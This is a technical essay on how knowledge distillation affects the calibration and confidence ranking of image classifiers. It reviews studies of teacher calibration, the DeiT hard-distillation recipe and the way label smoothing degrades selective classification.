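The gradient on each logit is the student's probability minus the target, so training lowers a logit when its probability is above the target and raises it when the probability is below. If the target for the true class is 0.85, training stops raising that logit once the probability reaches 0.85. With a one-hot label, training keeps raising it because the target is 1, which the probability never reaches.

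In an example with three classes, the true class is listed first and the target is an equal mix ($\lambda = 0.5$) of the true label and the teacher's output. On an easy image, the teacher outputs (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), so the target is (0.85, 0.125, 0.025). On a harder image, the teacher outputs (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) and is wrong about the class, but half of the target still comes from the true label, so the target is (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). The student in this example currently outputs (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) on both images.

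| Target | Gradient on the three logits |
|---|---|
| One-hot label (1, 0, 0) | −0.05, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Easy image (0.85, 0.125, 0.025) | 0.10, −0.085, −0.015 |
| Harder image (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.25, −0.21, −0.04 |

The one-hot label would make the student more confident on both images. The blended targets make it less confident, and the correction is two and a half times as strong on the harder image. One-hot labels don't distinguish the two images, so the information about their difficulty comes only from the teacher.

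When the teacher is very confident, the targets barely vary between images. If it gives the true class 0.99 on every image, the target is always 0.995. Even if its outputs vary between 0.985 and 0.999, the targets vary by only 0.007, compared with 0.15 in the example. Teachers are often this confident because they have usually trained on the same images and fit them closely.

Raising the temperature magnifies small differences between the teacher's outputs. At $T = 4$, an output of (0.99, 0.008, 0.002) becomes (0.66, 0.20, 0.14), and one of (0.999, 0.0009, 0.0001) becomes (0.79, 0.14, 0.08). The gap between their top probabilities grows from less than 0.01 to 0.12. But a teacher with exactly the same output on every husky would still give every husky the same target, because softening can only magnify differences that already exist.

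### Softening one network or both

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean softened the student's probabilities as well as the teacher's. Their teacher term compares $q$ with the student's probabilities at the same temperature, $p(T) = \text{softmax}(z/T)$. Engineers usually multiply this term by $T^2$ to keep the gradients from shrinking, which makes its gradient $\lambda T\,(p_k(T) - q_k)$.

The change has a large effect on the student's confidence. Suppose the student learns from the teacher alone ($\lambda = 1$) and matches it perfectly. If the engineer softens both networks, the student's logits must equal the teacher's, apart from an added constant. When the engineer removes the temperature after training, the student has the teacher's original confidence, 0.99 in the example above. If the engineer softens only the teacher, the student learns to output the softened value, 0.66, at its normal temperature.

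Zhang and Sabuncu compared the two versions on CIFAR-100 using self-distillation, with one ResNet-34 teaching another. They trained the teacher on one-hot labels, so it also serves as the vanilla baseline. The student's ECE was almost identical to the teacher's when they softened both networks, but generally much lower when they softened only the teacher. However, at $\lambda = 0.6$ and temperatures above 3, the student's ECE was large again, probably because the softened teacher's confidence was too low.

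For this pair, standard distillation did not improve calibration over vanilla training, but a small change to the loss improved it greatly. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) also points out that the leading statistical account of distillation does not include a temperature for the student. In that account, the student directly matches the teacher's softened predictions, which serve as an estimate of the truth.

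### Less noisy labels

That account comes from *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021), which starts from the idea that an image has true class probabilities, $p^*(x)$. Suppose that of 100 photographs as blurred as this one, 70 show huskies and 30 show malamutes. The dataset contains one label for the photograph, which amounts to a single draw from those probabilities.

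Suppose the student already outputs the correct 0.7 and 0.3. With a one-hot label its loss is 0.36 if the draw came up husky and 1.20 if it came up malamute, for an average of 0.61. With (0.7, 0.3) as the target, the loss is 0.61 every time. The two kinds of target give the same loss on average, but the one-hot label adds random variation that has nothing to do with the quality of the student. In general, the variance of the loss $\ell$ splits into two parts:

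$$\text{Var}(\ell) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\ell \mid x)\big]$$

A teacher that supplied the true probabilities would remove the second part, so the student's training loss would be a better guide to its performance on new images, especially when there are few training images. Menon and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with known true probabilities. With only a few training points, a linear classifier trained on those probabilities was noticeably more accurate than one trained on one-hot labels. The advantage shrank as the number of points grew towards 500.

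Real teachers only approximate $p^*$. For a teacher with probabilities $p^t$ and a dataset of $N$ images, Menon and colleagues prove that the distilled loss $\tilde R$ differs from the true expected loss $R$ by at most

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\text{Var}\big[p^t(x) \cdot \ell\big] + O\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|p^t(x) - p^*(x)\|\Big)^2$$

The sampling noise in the first term falls as the dataset grows, but the teacher's error in the second does not. One-hot labels are noisy but correct on average, so they don't add an error like the second term. An imperfect teacher should therefore help most when data are scarce, and could do harm when there is enough data. The formula is only an upper bound, so it can't be used to determine whether ImageNet's 1.3 million images are enough for the teacher to do harm.

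The bound also suggests that a teacher's probabilities matter more than its accuracy. Menon and colleagues trained ResNets of six depths, from 8 to 56 layers, on CIFAR-100 and used each to teach an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but their calibration error and test loss rose beyond 14 layers. The 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. *Revisit the Essence of Distilling Knowledge through Calibration* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also uses calibration to explain why a better teacher can produce a worse student.

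How bad can a teacher be and still beat one-hot labels? Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, give a formula for the case in which the teacher's probabilities equal the true ones plus random errors with mean zero and variance $\nu$. They compare the noise that remains in the gradients once the student has reached the best possible weights:

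$$\text{one-hot: } \; \mathbb{E}\sum_k \frac{\|J_k\|^2}{p^*_k}, \qquad \text{teacher: } \; \nu\, \mathbb{E}\sum_k \frac{\|J_k\|^2}{(p^*_k)^2}$$

Here $J_k$ measures how strongly the student's probability for class $k$ responds to its weights. A term-by-term comparison of the sums shows that the teacher is sure to do better if $\nu$ is smaller than every $p^*_k$. With true probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, this is a loose requirement, allowing errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.22. With 1,000 classes, the smallest probability can't exceed 0.001, so the standard deviation must be below about 0.03, and usually far below. A teacher that doesn't meet this condition may still help, but the result is less reassuring for ImageNet than for a toy problem.

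The assumption that errors average out to zero is a more serious limitation. An overconfident teacher errs in the same direction on nearly every image, so its errors do not average out over a long training run. Menon and colleagues' bound covers such errors, but they assume that the teacher and student train on separate images. The two usually share a training set, and the teacher's probabilities are most extreme on the images it has already fitted. Menon and colleagues mention cross-fitting as one remedy, which splits the data so that the teacher labels only images it did not train on.

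These theories are meant to explain why students are more accurate. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work on distillation as mainly about how well students generalize to new data. The experiments also focus on accuracy. Morad and colleagues tested teachers that average their predictions over many random draws of their weights, which tends to give better probabilities. One such ResNet-50 was only 0.26 points more accurate than an ordinary one, yet it raised a small student's accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6%. Morad and colleagues do not report how well calibrated the students were.

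A student whose outputs equalled the true class probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, and by Cattelan and Silva's argument no other score would rank its predictions better than those probabilities. The variance theory therefore gives a reason to expect distillation to improve both calibration and ranking, if the teacher's probabilities on the training images are close to the true ones.

### Smoothing that depends on the image

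Zhang and Sabuncu offer a different explanation, which doesn't require the teacher to be close to the truth. They treat its output as a prior belief about each image that discourages the student from extreme confidence. Label smoothing also does this, but it uses an equal prior for every image, whereas a teacher's prior is stronger on ambiguous images than on clear ones.

To separate the two effects, they gave label smoothing and self-distillation the same average strength. Label smoothing set the target for the true class at about 0.85 on every image. For self-distillation, they used $\lambda = 0.4$ and searched for a temperature at which the target for the true class averaged 0.85 but varied from image to image. They ran both methods and vanilla training five times each, with ResNets and DenseNets, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 200 bird species, and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.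 Both methods had a lower ECE than vanilla training, and self-distillation's was generally much lower than label smoothing's. Self-distillation was also more accurate than label smoothing in every experiment.

These are among the best-matched pairs available, because the teacher, student and baseline share an architecture and a training schedule. But they use the form of the distillation loss that softens only the teacher's outputs, so the results may not hold for the standard form.

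Zhang and Sabuncu also showed that a separate teacher is unnecessary. In their "Beta smoothing" method, a running average of the network being trained ranks the images in each batch by confidence, and the least confident images get the most smoothing. In most of the experiments, calibration compared well with that of self-distillation. Results were generally much worse when they assigned the same varied amounts of smoothing at random, so the amount has to follow the difficulty of the image, not just vary between images.

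If distillation works by restraining the network, it should help less when something else already restrains it. Zhang and Sabuncu found that the gain in accuracy from self-distillation shrank as they enlarged the training set or increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. They did not repeat these two tests for ECE. The variance theory also fits this pattern. Under either theory, distillation should help more on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, than on ImageNet.

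### Recalibrating the teacher

If students inherit their teachers' overconfidence, correcting the teacher should improve the student. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) first measured how closely teachers' calibration error correlates with their students' accuracy, by training two small students on CIFAR-100 with each of 17 teachers. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the two students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%. The teachers also differed in many other ways, so the correlation alone doesn't show that calibration caused the differences in student accuracy.

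Their follow-up is closer to a controlled experiment because it changes only the teacher's confidence. They divided the teacher's logits by 1.5, then ran standard distillation with $\lambda = 0.9$ and a temperature of $T = 4$ for both networks. They split ECE into an overconfident part, from the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and an underconfident part, from the other bins. The table gives the overconfident part in percentage points. ResNet32x4 and the two WRNs (wide residual networks) are convolutional networks, and ShuffleNetV1 is a compact one designed for phones.

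| Teacher and student | Teacher's logits | Teacher's overconfidence | Student's overconfidence | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | Unchanged | 9.3 | 16.9 | 72.7 |
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | Divided by 1.5 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 73.7 |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | Unchanged | 11.2 | 11.1 | 75.3 |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | Divided by 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 75.9 |

The student's overconfidence fell by half in one pair and by three quarters in the other, and accuracy rose slightly in both. Underconfidence stayed below 2 points for the teachers and below 1 point for the students.

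Most of these numbers can be predicted by assuming that the student copies the teacher's average confidence. A network's average confidence minus its accuracy equals the overconfident part of its ECE minus the underconfident part. Adding this difference to the unchanged WRN-40-2 teacher's accuracy of 75.6% gives an average confidence of about 86.8%. A student with that average confidence and an accuracy of 75.3% would be 11.5 points too confident, and the measured excess is 11.1 points. With the recalibrated teacher, the same calculation predicts an excess of 1.6 points, compared with a measured 2.2. For the ShuffleNetV1 student, it predicts 16.0 points with the unchanged teacher and 5.1 with the recalibrated one, compared with measured values of 16.9 and 8.2.

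A small model distilled from a large one can be overconfident even if the large one is perfectly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated teacher that is right 90% of the time has an average confidence of 90%, so a student that copies its confidence but is right only 80% of the time will be 10 points overconfident. ShuffleNetV1 is about 6 points less accurate than its teacher, which explains much of the calibration error it still had after the teacher's was nearly eliminated. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) also uses a large teacher and a small student to illustrate that distillation does not necessarily transfer calibration.

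Kim and colleagues' experiment compares a good teacher with a bad one. It doesn't show whether distillation beats vanilla training, because for the same students without a teacher they report only accuracy (70.5% for ShuffleNetV1 and 73.3% for WRN-16-2), not calibration error. The ordinary teacher made WRN-16-2's calibration worse if the undistilled network has an ECE of 5 points, but better if it has an ECE of 15.

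### The missing baseline

The nearest substitute is an experiment by Hebbalaguppe, Baranwal and colleagues (2024) in *Calibration Transfer via Knowledge Distillation*. They used the same dataset and type of teacher, WRN-40-2, but two other students, and they also trained each student without a teacher. They calibrated some of the teachers during training. One of their preferred methods for this, MDCA, adds a penalty when a network's average probability for a class differs from that class's share of the batch. All figures are percentages.

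| How the student was trained | WRN-40-1 accuracy | WRN-40-1 ECE | MobileNetV2 accuracy | MobileNetV2 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 70.04 | 11.16 | 66.09 | 7.76 |
| Vanilla, then temperature scaling | 70.04 | 2.57 | 66.09 | 2.33 |
| MDCA penalty, no teacher | 68.51 | 1.35 | 66.96 | 1.61 |
| Ordinary teacher | 69.60 | 15.18 | 67.15 | 6.05 |
| Teacher trained with MDCA | 71.07 | 0.98 | 68.67 | 1.52 |

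Distillation from an ordinary, overconfident teacher raised the calibration error of WRN-40-1 by 4 points and lowered that of MobileNetV2 by less than 2. Distillation from a calibrated teacher lowered both errors to about 1 point. In these experiments, the usual form of distillation therefore had no consistent effect on calibration, and the large improvement appeared only when the teacher had been specially calibrated.

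Even that improvement is less impressive because fitting a single temperature after vanilla training removes most of the calibration error in both students, and the MDCA penalty without a teacher comes within 0.4 points of the best result. The calibrated teacher more clearly improves accuracy, which is 1 to 2.6 points higher than with those alternatives.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tried six versions of the teacher, and the results for WRN-40-1 leave little doubt that calibration passes from teacher to student. The six students rank in the same order as their teachers by ECE, from 0.98 for the student of the best-calibrated teacher to 15.18 for the student of the worst. Five of the six are better calibrated than their teachers. When the students are MobileNetV2 models, one is out of order. MobileNetV2 is also an exception to the rule that students copy their teacher's average confidence.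 With the ordinary teacher's average confidence, it would have been 20 points overconfident, but its ECE was only 6.

Ordinary teachers gave better results in the same group's tests on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 that learned from an uncalibrated MobileNetV2, a much smaller network, had an ECE of 4.24, compared with 6.65 without a teacher. Self-distillation lowered MobileNetV2's ECE from 3.30 to 0.99 and hardly changed its accuracy. Temperature scaling without distillation gave an ECE of 0.96.

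Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also prove that, for linear classifiers with two classes, calibrated teachers produce calibrated students and uncalibrated teachers do not. The proof requires only that the average predicted probability equal the share of positive examples, a condition that a classifier could meet by giving every image the same probability. The theorem therefore supports the idea that calibration transfers from teacher to student, but it does not establish calibration in the usual sense, and their experiments are better evidence.

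### A student with four strong teachers

Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, report a much larger benefit. Their student was a slimmed-down MobileNet, and their four teachers were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The student learned from a teacher's probabilities at $T = 2$, without true labels. They report an ECE of 14.2% for the student without distillation and between 3.1% and 6.1% with ordinary distillation, depending on the teacher.

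These teachers were already fairly well calibrated, with ECEs from 0.5% to 6.2%, so the result agrees with Hebbalaguppe and colleagues' findings for calibrated teachers. The two teachers closest to the student in accuracy had ECEs of 6.2% and 2.9%, and their students had similar ECEs of 6.1% and 3.1%. One of these teachers was underconfident, and so was its student. The best teacher had 92% accuracy and was almost perfectly calibrated. Its student had 83% accuracy and an ECE of 4.0%, because it had learned some of the teacher's confidence without matching its accuracy.

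The size of the improvement depends on the baseline, and the paper's baseline numbers are unreliable. The 81.05% accuracy listed for the undistilled student is the figure given elsewhere in the paper for a student trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training photographs and their labels. On CIFAR-10, the paper lists the baseline with an accuracy of 96.35%, an average confidence of 98.63% and an ECE of 10.7%, but with that accuracy and confidence the ECE can't exceed about 5%. On ImageNet, the baseline's average confidence is 15.9 points above its accuracy, so its ECE must be at least 15.9%, but the paper gives 12.7%.

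The ImageNet results for the students are useful because controlled experiments on ImageNet are rare. Students of the three stronger teachers had ECEs of about 4%. The weakest teacher was only 66% accurate and had an ECE of 15.2%, and its student had an ECE of 19.4%. All four students also trained with mixup, so the experiment doesn't isolate the teacher's effect, but it does show that a bad teacher can leave a student badly calibrated on ImageNet too.

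### Poor teachers in public models

Galil and colleagues found that students in public model libraries usually had better confidence estimates than their ordinarily trained counterparts, even when their teachers' estimates were poor. Kim and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because a poor teacher can be better than none and still worse than a good one. In Hebbalaguppe and colleagues' table, for example, MobileNetV2 has an ECE of 7.76 without a teacher, 6.05 with a poor one and 1.52 with a good one. WRN-40-1 is a counterexample, since its calibration was worse with a poor teacher than with none.

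That should not happen according to Kim and colleagues' own reasoning. They describe an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of well-calibrated probabilities and the one-hot label, with a share $k$ for the label. In the distillation loss, the one-hot label then has a total weight of $1 - \lambda + \lambda k$ and the calibrated probabilities have a weight of $\lambda(1-k)$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $k = 0.8$, the weights are 0.82 and 0.18. On this view, an overconfident teacher only weakens the effect of distillation, and the student should end up somewhere between one trained ordinarily and one distilled from a well-calibrated teacher.

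The calculation leaves out the student's limited capacity. A small network trained on one-hot labels may never reach extreme confidence on hard images. When both networks are softened, the loss trains it to reproduce the logits of a larger network that does. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that softening the student pushes its logits up in this way. A large $\lambda$ would strengthen the effect, and *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (2023) reports that the high weights people normally choose leave the student highly uncalibrated. This can't be the full explanation, because MobileNetV2 improved with the same teacher as WRN-40-1.

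Many of the public models used a different loss that avoids this problem. The standard DeiT recipe, which several transformer families adopted, discards the teacher's probabilities and uses only its top class, as a second label alongside the true one. Dividing a teacher's logits by 1.5 or by 10 doesn't change its top class, so the teacher's calibration doesn't affect a student trained this way. This could explain why students of poorly calibrated teachers did well in Galil and colleagues' survey.

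Training on only the teacher's top class also removes the explanations for why the students did well. The top class is a one-hot label, so the student is no longer trained to predict 0.85 on easy images and 0.70 on hard ones. Some softening remains, because the student trains on two conflicting labels whenever the teacher disagrees with the true label, and this happens more often on hard images. But the result is much coarser than a full set of probabilities. In language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that students trained on the teacher's full distribution are well calibrated against the data, while students trained on its top choice are not.

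The two bodies of evidence also differ in their metrics. Galil and colleagues' main finding concerned ranking as well as calibration, but Kim, Hebbalaguppe, Medina and their colleagues, and Zhang and Sabuncu, report accuracy and calibration error without AUROC, which measures ranking. A lower ECE is weak evidence of better ranking, particularly in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If a student matched its teacher perfectly, dividing the teacher's logits by 1.5 before distillation would have the same effect as dividing the student's by 1.5 afterwards. The latter is ordinary temperature scaling, which can cut ECE from 11 points to 3 while barely changing the order of the predictions.

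## What else changes in a distilled training recipe

The ranking gains in the survey of public models probably came largely from vision transformers that learned only a teacher's top predicted class, a method that the controlled experiments did not test. Of the 55 distilled networks in Galil and colleagues' breakdown by family, 28 are XCiT models. *XCiT* (2021), which introduced this family, follows the DeiT recipe. Besides adding a teacher, that recipe can give the student a second output, and it weakens the effect of label smoothing and of mixing images. Either change could improve a network's confidence estimates even if the teacher contributed nothing.

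### The DeiT recipe

In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) set out to train vision transformers on ImageNet-1k alone, when the best earlier ones had needed up to 300 million extra images. A vision transformer represents each patch of the picture as a vector, called a token. It adds one more vector, the class token, which exchanges information with the patch tokens in every layer. A linear output layer, or head, then computes the 1,000 logits from the class token's final value alone.

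Touvron and colleagues tried two kinds of distillation. For soft distillation, the standard form with both networks softened, they used a temperature of 3 and gave the teacher's term a weight of 0.1. Hard distillation keeps only the teacher's top class $y_t$ and treats it as a second true label:

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{y} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{y_t}$$

They then added a distillation token, which passes through the network beside the class token and has its own head. The class head is trained to predict the true label, and the distillation head is trained to predict the teacher's top class. At test time, the network's probabilities are the average of the two heads' softmax outputs.

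The teacher was RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network with 82.9% accuracy. The table shows the students' ImageNet accuracy, in percent, for three transformer sizes.

| Version | 5 million parameters | 22 million | 86 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 72.2 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Soft distillation, one head | 72.2 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Hard distillation, one head | 74.3 | 80.9 | 83.0 |
| Two heads, class head alone | 73.9 | 80.9 | 83.0 |
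| Two heads, distillation head alone | 74.6 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| Two heads, averaged | 74.5 | 81.2 | 83.4 |

Soft distillation did not help, and hard distillation added 1 to 2 points, though a single head could achieve nearly all of that gain. This is odd if a teacher is useful because of its full set of probabilities. The settings may partly explain it, since with a weight of 0.1 and a temperature of 3, the teacher's term is multiplied by 0.3 in the gradient, compared with 0.9 for the true label's term.

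Hard labels may also pass on some of the teacher's doubt about difficult images. The student sees a different random crop of each photograph every time, and Touvron and colleagues point out that the teacher's top class can change with the crop. Suppose that during training the teacher picks husky for 70% of the crops of one photograph and malamute for the other 30%. Each target is one-hot, but their average is 0.7 for husky and 0.3 for malamute. For an easy photograph of a husky, the teacher would pick husky every time. The teacher also labels the crop rather than the whole photograph. If a crop of a landscape cuts off the small cat in the corner, the true label is still "cat", but the teacher can predict another class.

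A distilled network may also have been trained for longer than its undistilled counterpart. The accuracy of the largest DeiT model levels off after about 400 passes through the training set without a teacher, but with one it rises from 83.4% after 300 passes to 84.2% after 1,000. Developers therefore have a reason to train only the distilled version for longer. The XCiT models that take images of 384 by 384 pixels had an extra round of fine-tuning, with a teacher that had also been fine-tuned at that resolution. A fair comparison would need an undistilled model that had the same extra round without the teacher.

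### What each head learns to output

DeiT changes the true labels in two ways before the student sees them. It applies label smoothing with a weight of $\alpha = 0.1$, and it combines pairs of images by blending (mixup) or pasting (CutMix). If a share $m$ of the combined image comes from image A and the rest from image B, the target is

$$t = (1-\alpha)\big(m\,y_A + (1-m)\,y_B\big) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

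The timm documentation page *mixup cutmix* shows a single function that both mixes and smooths the labels, with the smoothing weight as an argument. With a weight of 0.1 on ImageNet, the target for an image that is 70% husky and 30% teapot is 0.6301 for husky, 0.2701 for teapot and 0.0001 for each of the other 998 classes.

These changes don't apply to the teacher's label. The teacher classifies the combined image, and the distillation head's target is 1 for the class the teacher predicts and 0 for the rest. The next table shows the target for husky when the teacher also predicts husky.

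| Training image | No teacher | Class head | Distillation head | One head, hard distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 70% husky, 30% teapot | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.82 |

The last column follows from the loss for hard distillation, which gives each label half the weight. For an image that is all husky, the combined target is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{K}\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,y \;=\; \Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)\,y + \frac{\alpha/2}{K}$$

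This is label smoothing with a weight of 0.05. So when the teacher agrees with the label of an uncombined image, hard distillation with one head is the same as ordinary training with half the smoothing. (Touvron and colleagues' formula includes the true label, but their results table lists the one-headed distilled runs as using no true labels. If the table is right, those students had no smoothing.) With two heads, the class head keeps the full smoothing and the distillation head has none. If both heads reached their targets, their average would again be 0.95.

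The distillation head should therefore be the more confident of the two, and Touvron and colleagues' counts of disagreements suggest that it is. Averaging softmax outputs favours whichever head is more confident. The heads of the largest student choose different classes on 5.0% of the test images. When they agree, the average must choose the same class, so it can differ from either head only within that 5.0%. It differs from the class head on 3.3% of test images and from the distillation head on 1.9%. When the heads disagree, the average therefore matches the distillation head more often (3.1% of test images) than the class head (1.7%).

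### Three explanations for the gain

Touvron and colleagues removed parts of their recipe one at a time, but they measured only the effect on accuracy. *XCiT* does not report calibration or ranking either. The explanations below are therefore inferences from how the recipe works.

Accuracy figures support the obvious explanation that the teacher supplies useful information. When Touvron and colleagues used a DeiT model to teach another of the same size, the student reached 81.9% accuracy, only 0.1 points better than with no teacher. A less accurate convolutional teacher (80.0%) produced a student with 82.7%. Both students had two heads and the same treatment of labels, so the difference must come from the teacher. But confidence can depend on different parts of a training recipe than accuracy does.

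Averaging two heads could improve the ranking of predictions even if the teacher has no special knowledge. Suppose the class head gives husky 0.70 and malamute 0.20, while the distillation head gives them 0.10 and 0.80. The averages are 0.40 and 0.50, so the network predicts malamute with a confidence of 0.50, lower than either head's. Confidence doesn't drop this way when the heads agree. Errors are more common when the heads disagree, so averaging tends to move errors down the ranking.

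This effect has limits. The averaged network is wrong on 16.6% of images, while the heads disagree on only 5.0%, so in at least two thirds of its errors both heads chose the same wrong class. Averaging also does nothing if both heads learn the same targets. Touvron and colleagues tried this by training a transformer with two class tokens and no teacher. The tokens converged to almost the same vector, their outputs were nearly identical, and accuracy did not improve. Averaging such similar outputs could hardly have changed confidence either. The explanation may not apply to XCiT at all, because *XCiT* describes a class token but no distillation token, which suggests that its distilled networks have only one head.

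How the software combines the two heads also affects calibration. The DeiT paper adds their softmax outputs, but MMPretrain, a library of image models, averages their logits. Suppose one head gives the right class 0.99, the other gives it 0.60, and each splits the rest equally between the same two other classes. Adding the softmax outputs and normalizing gives a confidence of 0.80, while averaging the logits gives 0.92. The same trained network can therefore have two different ECEs, and the one measured in a survey of downloaded models depends on the library's method.

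The third explanation is dilution. A network without a teacher learns entirely from smoothed and mixed labels, whereas a distilled one learns partly from labels that are neither smoothed nor mixed. If smoothing and mixing harm the ranking, the student may do better because it gets less of both. Its calibration could also improve, since a network whose targets on mixed images are often around 0.6 may be underconfident on ordinary test images, and targets closer to 1 would correct that. Even with no information from the teacher, then, dilution could produce the higher AUROC and lower ECE that Galil and colleagues found. It is a poor explanation for the higher accuracy, though, because accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.8% when Touvron and colleagues removed both mixup and CutMix from ordinary training.

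An experiment could separate the three by training the same two-headed network three times on the same schedule, changing only the second head's target.

| Target of the second head | What this run adds to the one before |
|---|---|
| The same smoothed and mixed label as the first head | A second head (compared with one head) |
| The true label, unsmoothed; for a mixed image, the class with the larger share | Less smoothing and mixing |
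| The teacher's top class | The teacher's information |

Each run would need several random starts and measurements of AUROC and ECE. A quicker test, which needs no training, is to download the two-headed DeiT students and score each head separately. If the class head alone ranks its predictions as well as the average of the two heads does, averaging is not responsible for the gain.

### How much damage label smoothing does

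Dilution can explain the better ranking only if smoothing or mixing makes ranking worse. There is direct evidence that smoothing does. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch and varied only the smoothing weight. They left out mixup and CutMix because these also change the labels. On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, using only random crops and flips as augmentation. They also trained DeepLabV3+, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, on the street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset. They used the largest softmax probability as the measure of confidence in all these experiments.

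Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the networks answered everything. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon became worse than the vanilla ones, and more smoothing made them worse still. At a 1% error limit, every smoothed ImageNet network had close to zero coverage. In one street scene, the smoothed and vanilla networks both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident about it.

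In a harder test, Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes. The networks had trained only on photographs, so they made many more mistakes on the sketches. For each network, the table covers the 9,088 images, a tenth of the total, on which it was most confident.

| Smoothing weight | ResNet-50: sketches among them | ResNet-50: errors | ViT-S/16: sketches among them | ViT-S/16: errors |
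|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 168 (1.8%) | 559 | 125 (1.4%) |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 470 (5.2%) | 859 | 260 (2.9%) |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 774 (8.5%) | 1,161 | 357 (3.9%) |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 905 (10.0%) | 1,470 | 548 (6.0%) |

At a smoothing weight of 0.1, the value used in DeiT, confident errors almost triple for the ResNet and double for the transformer. The error rate also rises among the photographs in this top tenth, from 1.2% to 2.3% for the ResNet and from 1.1% to 1.9% for the transformer. Errors increase steadily with the smoothing weight in both networks, so chance variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation.

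Xia and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, small networks on two tables of customer data, and a text classifier on film reviews. The customer data and review results add little evidence because those networks were trained with an extreme smoothing weight of 0.6. The tabular networks also made too few errors to produce precise curves.

The study plots risk against coverage but does not report AUROC, Galil and colleagues' main ranking measure. A network that makes fewer errors overall but more among its most confident answers must be ranking that part of its predictions worse. But a few dozen very confident errors can sharply reduce coverage at 99% accuracy while barely changing AUROC, which gives equal weight to every pair of one correct and one incorrect prediction. The size of smoothing's effect on AUROC therefore remains uncertain.

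Xia and colleagues also checked the training recipes of classifiers that had done badly in the large survey. They found label smoothing in the recipes for EfficientNet-V2, DeiT, Swin (a transformer family) and ConvNeXt (a convolutional family), and in torchvision's training code. EfficientNet-V2-XL, which cannot reach 95% accuracy at any threshold, behaves much like the networks they trained with label smoothing.

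Galil and colleagues' comparison of transformer recipes seems to contradict this, because it lists a smoothing weight of 0.1 for all three excellent teacher-free recipes. But Xia and colleagues checked the papers and code behind those recipes and could not confirm that any of them used smoothing. Touvron and colleagues' comparison also lists no smoothing for the original vision transformer. Galil and colleagues' entries are probably mistaken. If so, smoothing is like CutMix in that the weaker recipes tend to use it and the excellent ones don't.

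Smoothing can't be the only cause, because the version of DeiT III without pretraining used no smoothing and still belonged to the weaker group in the same comparison. It did use mixup and CutMix. Xia and colleagues leave these methods to future work but cite experiments by Fei Zhu and colleagues in which mixup sometimes harmed selective prediction. DeiT's distillation dilutes both the mixing and the smoothing, so either could contribute to the student's advantage.

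### Why smoothing blurs the ranking

A network that fitted its smoothed targets perfectly would output $(1-\alpha)p^*_k + \alpha/K$ for class $k$, where $p^*_k$ is the true probability of that class for the image. This would lower high confidences without changing how images rank by top probability, so the damage to the ranking must arise because networks fit some images better than others.

Xia and colleagues trace it to the gradients on the logits. Averaged over the possible labels of an image, the gradients without and with smoothing are

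$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - p^*_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{smooth}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \Big[(1-\alpha)\,p^*_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}\Big]$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the part that smoothing adds:

$$\alpha\Big(p^*_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

For the class the network predicts, $p^*_k$ is the probability that the prediction is correct. A positive gradient means training pushes the logit down, so smoothing pushes the largest logit down more when the prediction is likely to be correct. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing weight of 0.1, the extra downward push is 0.095 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being correct and 0.030 for one with a 30% chance. If both predictions started with equal confidence, smoothing would tend to leave the one less likely to be correct with the higher confidence.

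The same thing happens with individual labels. If the prediction matches the label, the extra push is $\alpha(1 - 1/K)$, or 0.0999. If it doesn't, the extra push is $-\alpha/K$, which raises the logit very slightly.

Xia and colleagues found that, among test predictions with the same softmax confidence, the smoothed ResNet-50's errors had larger top logits than its correct answers. In the vanilla network, the top logits were about the same for both groups. Uneven suppression would produce this pattern, and it explains why rescaling the logits after training can repair smoothed networks.

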